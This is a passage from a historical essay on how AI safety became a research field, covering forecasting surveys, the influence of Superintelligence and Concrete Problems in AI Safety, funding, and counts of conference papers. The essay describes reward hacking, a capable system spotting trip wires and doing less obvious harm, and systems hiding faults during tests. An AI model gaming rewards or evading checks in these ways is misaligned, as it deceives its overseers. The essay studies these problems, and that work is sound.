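After AI researchers stopped discussing human-level AI, most of the discussion came from people outside the field. Muehlhauser's collection contains 65 forecasts by individuals. Five are from the earliest AI scientists and 18 from the futurists who gathered in the 1990s around mailing lists such as the Extropians' and SL4. Another 23 are from interviews that one transhumanist, Alexander Kruel, conducted in 2011 and 2012. The winters may therefore help to explain who wrote the first books, among them a philosopher, an economist and a documentary maker.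 Bostrom told Khatchadourian that academics had avoided the subject because they did not want people to confuse them with "flaky, crackpot type of things".

### What experts expected

Another version of the progress explanation is that by 2012 experts had come to expect human-level AI much sooner than before. Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013: people at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, people at the Oxford AGI meetings, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most cited authors in the field. They asked when there would be a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Of the 549 people they approached, 170 (31 per cent) replied. The median dates were 2022, 2040 and 2075, and Pueyo cites the first two. Among the most cited authors, the median date for a 50 per cent chance was 2050,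 which is probably why some writers give 2040 for this survey and others 2050.

The main objection is that the people who answered may not represent researchers in general. About two-thirds of the replies came from people at the two conferences, and someone who travels to a meeting on AGI is more likely than most researchers to think it is coming. Anyone who thought the question was silly could ignore the email, and most people approached did not answer. Khatchadourian calls such polls unscientific. Sandberg, whose institute ran several of them, thinks they mainly show how little experts agree, and he gives good reasons to doubt the averages as forecasts.

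But a survey from 1972 suggests that expectations had not changed much. Of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI, 27 per cent expected human-level AI within 20 years and another 32 per cent within 50, so the median respondent expected it in 20 to 50 years. In 2012 and 2013, the median respondent gave even odds of human-level AI in a little under 30 years. The questions and samples were different, so the exact figures are not closely comparable. Still, if expecting human-level AI within a few decades was enough to make people write books in 2012, the same expectation should have been enough in 1972.

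Past forecasts were also a poor reason for anyone to change their mind. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine in 1978, but by 1970 he had moved the date to 1994, give or take ten years. Armstrong and Sotala examined an earlier version of the collection of forecasts that Muehlhauser used, and found that more than a third of forecasters predicted human-level AI was 15 to 25 years away. Experts' forecasts were much like everyone else's. Muehlhauser warned against reading too much into the patterns, because many of the forecasts came from a few connected groups and contractors working with MIRI had assembled the original collection.

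Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh were more impressed by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of the field. His 1965 report, "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence", argued that the methods of the time would not lead to general intelligence. They thought he had been right about a good deal, though he sometimes overstated his case. Muehlhauser expected little from a philosopher who had written his dissertation on Heidegger, but he came to the same view after reading the report. He found that AI researchers had barely answered Dreyfus, and had often misrepresented him when they did. Researchers who handled their best-informed sceptic this badly were unlikely to produce careful forecasts. But Dreyfus's success in criticising the methods of the 1960s was not evidence about deep learning.

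Sandberg notes that expert surveys since then have usually given earlier dates. In 2026, however, the median expert on a Forecasting Research Institute panel still gave 2050 as the date for AGI, using a demanding definition and assuming that it arrives this century.

### Why people read the books

Progress in AI better explains why people read the books than why their authors wrote them. When *Superintelligence* came out in July 2014, the Atari paper was seven months old and Google had owned DeepMind for less than six months. Khatchadourian suggested that the book had struck a nerve "perhaps" because of the recent advances. He was right to hedge, because that year's articles and endorsements had also given the book a great deal of publicity.

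The change of mood among AI researchers is easier to document. Stuart Russell told Khatchadourian that nearly all the colleagues he had asked had seen unexpected progress. He mentioned a four-legged robot that kept its balance when one of its designers tried to kick it over. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio of MIT said that describing the content of a picture was one of the hardest things a machine could do, and that it would take at least 20 more years of research. A month later Google announced a network that could write captions such as "Two pizzas sitting on top of a stove top". Poggio replied that the network did not understand what it saw, though he admitted that human intelligence might work the same way. Tom Mitchell, who had served on the sceptical panel of 2009, had felt 25 years earlier that there were "gaping holes" in what the field knew, but he no longer did.

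These researchers were not necessarily expecting AGI soon. Geoffrey Hinton, whose group had won the ImageNet contest, said in 2015 that AGI would come "no sooner than 2070". But researchers who have just been surprised by a result may be more willing to listen to a warning about AGI, even if it is still decades away.

Bostrom's experience also suggests that the audience had changed more than the argument. He had published its central steps in a journal in 2012, and Yudkowsky's chapter on the same danger dates from 2008. In 2015 Bostrom recalled "all these long years when nobody else seemed to pay attention at all". By then he was travelling abroad nearly every month to speak, and the Future of Humanity Institute had announced that *Superintelligence* was on the *New York Times* science bestseller list, alongside books by Malcolm Gladwell and Daniel Kahneman. Some of the added attention came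 because *Superintelligence* was a book rather than a journal article. Barrat's book, which came out two months before the Atari paper, had a quieter reception. That is also consistent with progress in AI explaining the timing, though it may have had other causes.

Warwick's well-publicised *March of the Machines* appeared in 1997, two months before Deep Blue beat Kasparov in a match that newspapers around the world covered, but no run of books followed. Deep Blue could only play chess, which made it easier to dismiss than a system that taught itself seven games. Very few other people were working on a book about AI risk in 1997, whereas by the time of the ImageNet result several authors had been working on the subject for years.

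## How machine learning researchers took up AI safety

The first-wave books gave engineers little to work on. Brundage had found that none of the better solutions in *Superintelligence* was detailed enough to put into practice, and few of the grants funded by Musk's gift went to deep learning. In June 2016, six months after the last of the eight books, six researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published a list of problems that they thought were ready for experiments. Most of the later growth in AI safety took place among researchers like these, and it is less clear how much the books contributed to it.

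### A cleaning robot and five problems

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) is about accidents, meaning unintended harm that a system does because of mistakes in its design or training. A designer might give the system the wrong objective, or might be able to recognise good behaviour but find it impractical to check often. Even with the right objective, a system might do harm because it has learned from too little experience or the wrong kind. These mistakes lead to five problems, which the paper illustrates with an imaginary robot that cleans an office.

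| Problem | What the robot might do | Proposed experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is quicker than going round it | Have a program move a block past obstacles that nobody has told it to avoid |
| Reward hacking | Close its eyes so that it sees no mess | Let a program distort its own perception and see whether it still does the task |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away a phone because it can't keep asking what belongs to someone | Have a program learn an Atari game from very few direct reports of its score |
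| Safe exploration | Put a wet mop in an electrical socket | Build toy worlds with disasters that a careful program could predict |
| Distributional shift | Clean an office with chemicals that suited a factory | Train a speech recogniser that reports low confidence when noise makes it unreliable |

Most of these worries were familiar, but researchers now had a way to test whether a remedy worked. Wiener's bottle factory had the wrong objective, Yampolskiy had written about machines that alter their own record of success, and Yudkowsky's story of the tanks and the cloudy days illustrated distributional shift.

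The vase example shows how this changed the discussion. A designer can penalise the robot for breaking a vase, but nobody can list everything a robot might break. One remedy is to measure how much the room has changed from its original state and subtract this from the reward. But a robot trained this way would also try to stop people from changing the room. A better version compares the room with how it would have been if the robot had done nothing. Doing nothing can also cause harm, though, for instance when the robot is carrying a heavy box. The result also depends on how the designer describes the room, since a spinning fan could count as staying the same or as constantly changing.

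Another remedy is to limit the robot's influence over its surroundings. Omohundro and Bostrom had argued in words that machines would seek power. Amodei and colleagues considered an existing mathematical measure of power, called empowerment, which is roughly how much information an agent's actions can transmit to its future surroundings. They found that a button that cuts off electricity to a million houses would give a machine only one bit of empowerment, because the machine can only press it or not press it. A penalty on empowerment would therefore hardly discourage the machine from keeping the button. The mathematical definition let them show exactly where the idea fails, which is hard to do with a phrase like "docile enough".

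Small cases of reward hacking had already happened. An evolutionary program meant to design a timekeeping circuit had produced one that picked up radio signals from a nearby computer. Learning programs had found glitches that let them win video games. The paper suggested leaving deliberate loopholes as trip wires, so that people could catch a system exploiting one. It also warned that a sufficiently capable system might recognise the trip wire and do less obvious harm elsewhere, which is close to Bostrom's treacherous turn.

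Amodei and colleagues also suggested why the problems had received so little study. Side effects are more likely in complicated environments, and a program has to be quite sophisticated to hack its reward in a dangerous way. Most earlier programs were too simple to make either problem urgent. This helps explain why machine learning researchers were silent for so long, but not why philosophers were, since philosophers did not need a working system.

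### Leaving superintelligence out

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) cited *Superintelligence* as an example of the "extreme scenarios" that had dominated public discussion. It said that accidents could be discussed without such scenarios, and that invoking them could make the discussion speculative and imprecise. *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (Olah 2016), Google's announcement of the paper, called most previous discussion "very hypothetical and speculative". OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016) described the paper's problems as "very practical".

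People who worried about superintelligence welcomed the paper. Krakovna (2016), a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, called it a milestone in the institute's article *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*. She thought the problems mattered for both near-term and long-term safety. Researchers could work on the vase problem whether they feared superintelligence or considered it nonsense, because they only had to agree on the experiment. It remained an open question whether a method that protects vases would also restrain a superintelligence.

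Researchers soon built some of the proposed experiments. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), which calls the paper that proposed them a landmark, describes AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of simple simulated environments. One tests whether a program can reach its destination without irreversibly changing its surroundings. A method that treats the stated reward as an incomplete description of what the designer wants avoided side effects to some degree. Yudkowsky had proposed something similar in 2001, but researchers could now test it.

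Experimental work also had weaknesses. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), Raji and Dobbe matched three of the five problems with real-world cases and looked for aspects that the original categories did not cover. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) objects to the usual standards of evidence. Machine learning researchers normally report average performance and would consider success in 99.9 per cent of cases excellent, but safety researchers should care most about the other 0.1 per cent and have to allow for systems that hide their faults during a test. Navaie examined a pilot sample of ten alignment papers and found that none supported its main claim by citing an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break the system. One person coded the papers, so the true rate could be well above zero, but independent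 checking is probably not routine.

### Money, posts and signatures

Stuart Russell opened the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in August 2016 with about $5.6 million from Open Philanthropy. He wanted machines to be uncertain about what people want and to learn it from them. *Concrete Problems* discusses a version in which a person and a machine work together towards the person's goals. Such a machine may have a reason to let the person switch it off, because the person's attempt to do so is evidence that it was about to do something the person didn't want. Amodei and colleagues thought the method was promising but still far from a practical system that could avoid side effects in general.

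In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave $3.75 million to MIRI and $30 million to OpenAI, a laboratory that was trying to build AGI. OpenAI's grant was about four times what the Future of Life Institute had awarded to its 37 winners combined in 2015. Holden Karnofsky, who had criticised the Singularity Institute in 2012, joined OpenAI's board as part of the deal. Funding for safety was now going to people who might create the danger, which made sense if they were going to build AGI anyway, but also helped them to build it.

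In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute took AI researchers back to Asilomar, where they agreed on 23 principles. The organisers kept only principles that at least 90 per cent of the participants supported. One was that people should plan for catastrophic and existential risks in proportion to their expected impact, and another was that they should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity. These principles went further than the institute's 2015 open letter. But they were not binding, and no government agency made them a condition of funding, although one had done so with the biologists' 1975 recommendations.

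The laboratories also set up safety teams. Dario Amodei had moved from Google Brain to OpenAI by that August, when the Future of Life Institute (2016) interviewed him. In 2017 he and others at OpenAI and DeepMind asked people which of two short clips showed better behaviour by a program, trained a second program to predict their answers, and used its predictions to train the first. The method partly solved the problem of scalable oversight, since people had to judge only a small fraction of what the program did. Companies later used it in their products to make language models follow instructions. In 2021 Amodei, Olah and several colleagues left to found Anthropic, which develops its own models.

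A safety team within a company depends on the company's priorities. In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team on superintelligence and promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had both played down the danger when *Superintelligence* came out. Yann LeCun, who had also played it down, did not sign. The statement was easy to sign because it gave no probability and proposed no policy, but unlike the 2015 letter, it explicitly mentioned extinction.

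### Counting the papers

In 2020 the LessWrong commenter Dagon guessed that the percentage of AI writing about risk had always been about the same. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) provides figures for the years since then, using language models to classify 69,290 papers accepted between 2020 and 2025 by ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics.

| Year | Accepted papers | Safety papers | Share |
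|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6,946 | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2023 | 10,736 | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 14,513 | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 20,160 | 1,282 | 6.4% |

The conferences nearly tripled in size, but the share of papers on safety rose about thirteenfold, so Dagon's guess does not hold for these years. The share rose fastest between 2023 and 2024, by 2.5 percentage points, though the number of safety papers rose more the following year, by 702 compared with 420. In 2025 safety overtook ethics, whose share had stayed between 5 and 7 per cent throughout. The figures begin too late to show whether anything happened around 2012.

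These numbers depend on what counts as safety. Silva used a narrow definition, adapted from the laboratories' own policies and research agendas, that covered work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control or catastrophe. Research into how a model represents or reasons about things counted, even in a toy model, but making an ordinary image classifier more robust did not. Silva used one model to screen titles and abstracts, keeping every paper that might be about safety or ethics, and another to remove papers in which this was only a side issue.

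A different company's model gave the same results as the first round of sorting 98 per cent of the time. The match was lower, at 85 per cent, on whether safety or ethics was one of a paper's main aims, and much of that could have been chance. The yearly totals are therefore approximate, but the growth looks real because the looser count from the first round rose in the same way.

Few of these 2,182 papers are about the danger that the first-wave books described. Interpretability, the attempt to explain what happens inside a model, accounts for 35 per cent. Another 19 per cent are about red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its faults, and 18 per cent are about training models to behave as intended. Only 28 papers, or 1.3 per cent, deal mainly with scheming, dangerous capabilities, biological risks or controlling a model that may be working against its users. The abstract theory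 of rational agents, the area closest to much of MIRI's work, fell from 17.6 per cent of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6 per cent in 2025. The number of papers in this area rose slightly, from about six to eight, but its share fell because research on other safety topics grew much faster.

Silva mainly wanted to show what this research leaves out. About 11 per cent of the safety abstracts mention harm that AI causes to people or social groups, and none names Black communities. Among the ethics abstracts, 78 per cent mention such harm. Part of this difference follows from the definitions, which put most work on social bias under ethics. Silva acknowledges this and also checked the vocabulary of the 254 papers focused on race, however they were classified. Only three described racial harm in terms of safety. This is good evidence that researchers use the word "safety" narrowly, though an abstract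 may leave out harms that the paper itself discusses.

### Two fields that seldom write together

The divide Müller noticed in 2015 between "normal ethics" and "existential risks" also shows up in who writes papers with whom. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) searched 102,329 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. They then used a language model to discard papers mainly about something else, which left 6,442. They classified papers that matched only safety keywords as pure safety, those that matched only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and the rest as mixed.

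Their definition of safety was much broader than Silva's and included most work on robustness and explanation. Silva also classified 1,882 of the papers they had labelled safety, and put only 27 per cent of them in the safety class. The two studies should not be combined into a single account of the field's size.

Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations joined two safety researchers or two ethics researchers. If people in two groups of similar size chose their co-authors at random, the figure would be about half. But 51 per cent of the researchers they analysed, all of whom had at least two papers in the collection, were mixed, meaning they worked in both fields. The percentages published for safety, ethics and overall are consistent only if Roytburg and Miller left out collaborations with mixed researchers or assigned each mixed researcher to one field. The 83.1 per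 cent figure therefore shows that specialists keep to their own field, not that hardly anyone works in both.

Another of their measures suggests a narrower gap. A chain of five or fewer co-authorships connects 16.9 per cent of pairs made up of one safety and one ethics researcher, fewer than the 21.5 per cent expected by chance. Such a chain connects only 15 per cent of pairs of ethics researchers, so on this measure they are less closely connected to one another than to safety researchers.

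### Was the field older than the books?

Roytburg and Miller give the usual history, in which AI safety began with Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and *Concrete Problems* then turned their concerns into a technical programme. Navaie credits Bostrom as the first to present alignment as a preventive project separate from making AI more capable, although Yudkowsky had decided by 2003 that safety had to come first.

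Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) concluded in *AI Safety for Everyone* that AI safety is a natural extension of older work on making aircraft, medicines and computer networks safe, and that existential risk is only one part of the field. They searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed work for papers on AI that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and followed up references from 11 influential papers. From 2,783 results they selected 383. The largest group was about noisy or unusual data, and the smallest was about undesirable behaviour such as resisting correction. They compared the search for reliable classifiers with reliability engineering, and training in simulated worlds with flight simulators. They worried that identifying the field with existential risk would drive away researchers who do not believe in that risk.

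Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh are probably right about many of the people involved. A researcher can want a medical program to cope with a blurred scan without having read Bostrom. Their account is weaker as history, because a search for "robust" will find many papers on robustness. Similar methods are also poor evidence that one field took them from another, since two groups can start using simulators independently. *Concrete Problems* mentions engineers who had formally verified an aircraft collision-avoidance system, but notes that such proofs are often not feasible for modern machine learning. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) likewise accepts that some methods of software safety apply to AI but warns against relying on them alone. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's search also ended on 1 November 2023, before most of the growth that Silva measured, and, as they acknowledge, left out forums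 such as LessWrong.

*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) traces safety and ethics research back to safety engineering, including Charles Perrow's work on accidents, and the early focus on alignment to Bostrom and Yudkowsky. It adds that the field widened to include system safety in response to criticism. This order of events fits the earlier books, which hardly used Perrow. The field may have adopted safety engineering as a predecessor later, rather than grown out of it.

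### A close-knit community

Much of that criticism was about the people in the field. In a 2024 ethnography, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues described AI safety as a community that had developed mostly outside universities, whose members shared a concern with catastrophic risk and a vocabulary, and had overlapping sources of funding. They thought this small community had gained disproportionate influence. Bo and colleagues report the related complaint that its ties to effective altruism and LessWrong's rationalism encouraged people to think alike and excluded outsiders.

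The laboratories' policies are evidence of that influence, because their priorities closely match the community's. Silva observes that the laboratories mostly agree on which dangers should trigger extra safeguards: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Few have a trigger for discrimination, though Nvidia and Cohere cover it.

The field has outgrown this description in some ways. Using a broad definition, Roytburg and Miller counted 9,634 authors who had published on safety and not on ethics, most of them only once. That is too many to form a single circle of friends. A small group can still influence which questions a larger one studies, but neither that influence nor the transhumanist origins of some of its members makes its claims about AI false. If its members do think alike, though, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached their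 views independently.

### How much the first wave can claim

*Concrete Problems* cites *Superintelligence* and research from Bostrom's institute and MIRI, and takes some of its problems from MIRI's more philosophical work. It was also partly a reaction to the public discussion that the first books on AI risk had encouraged. Two of its authors had already written informally about AI safety.

The later growth is harder to credit to the books. A student who read *Superintelligence* when it came out in 2014 and changed subject could have finished a doctorate by 2020, yet Silva found only 34 safety papers among nearly 7,000 that year. The steep rise came almost ten years after the book and soon after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and millions of people began using a language model. Red-teaming, alignment training and safeguards grew along with such products. A company that sells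 a chatbot has to stop it from insulting customers or explaining how to make a bomb, whatever its staff think about superintelligence. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, who defined safety research more broadly, found that it grew from 2016 and also attributed this partly to the spread of deep learning.

The first wave of books probably had more effect on who was ready when the products arrived. By 2022, some laboratories had safety teams, Berkeley had a centre, donors had funded safety work for years, and researchers shared a vocabulary. Without the books, companies would still have tested their chatbots, but they might have called it quality control, and fewer people would have asked whether the same methods would work on much more capable systems. Counting papers cannot test this, because no comparable field developed without a book like *Superintelligence*.

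### The books that came later

Books on AI risk continued to appear during the slow years. Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) and Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) were for general readers, and Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* (2020) told the story largely through machine learning researchers and their experiments. By then an author could interview people whose job was AI safety, whereas Barrat mostly had to ask AI developers whether they had thought about safety.

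In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with the trade publisher Little, Brown. According to Roytburg and Miller, Yudkowsky holds that any superintelligence built with current methods would be uncontrollable and lead to human extinction. Bostrom had concluded only that catastrophe was a plausible default outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares also said more than Bostrom about real systems, arguing that engineers grow a modern AI through training instead of designing it part by part, so nobody can simply write in the goals they want. Good had expected much the same in 1962.

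Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence* for patient readers and hoped to interest researchers. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for the public and politicians, using short chapters and parables, and asked governments to stop the development of superintelligence by international agreement. Both books became *New York Times* bestsellers. Reviewers disagreed sharply about the second, with some finding its warning persuasive and others thinking it used parables in place of evidence. The main difficulty is the certainty of its title, since a reader can accept that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence without accepting that everyone who tries will fail.

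*Superintelligence* appeared when only a handful of people held academic posts in AI safety. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out after the steepest rise in safety papers and more than two years after the extinction statement, so it can't have caused either. Yudkowsky had been making its central argument for over 20 years, and by 2025 he could expect newspapers to review a book about it.

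In 2009, the AAAI's panel of leading researchers discussed how to reassure the public about AI. In July 2026, some employees of the laboratories building AI systems published an open letter about their own concerns.
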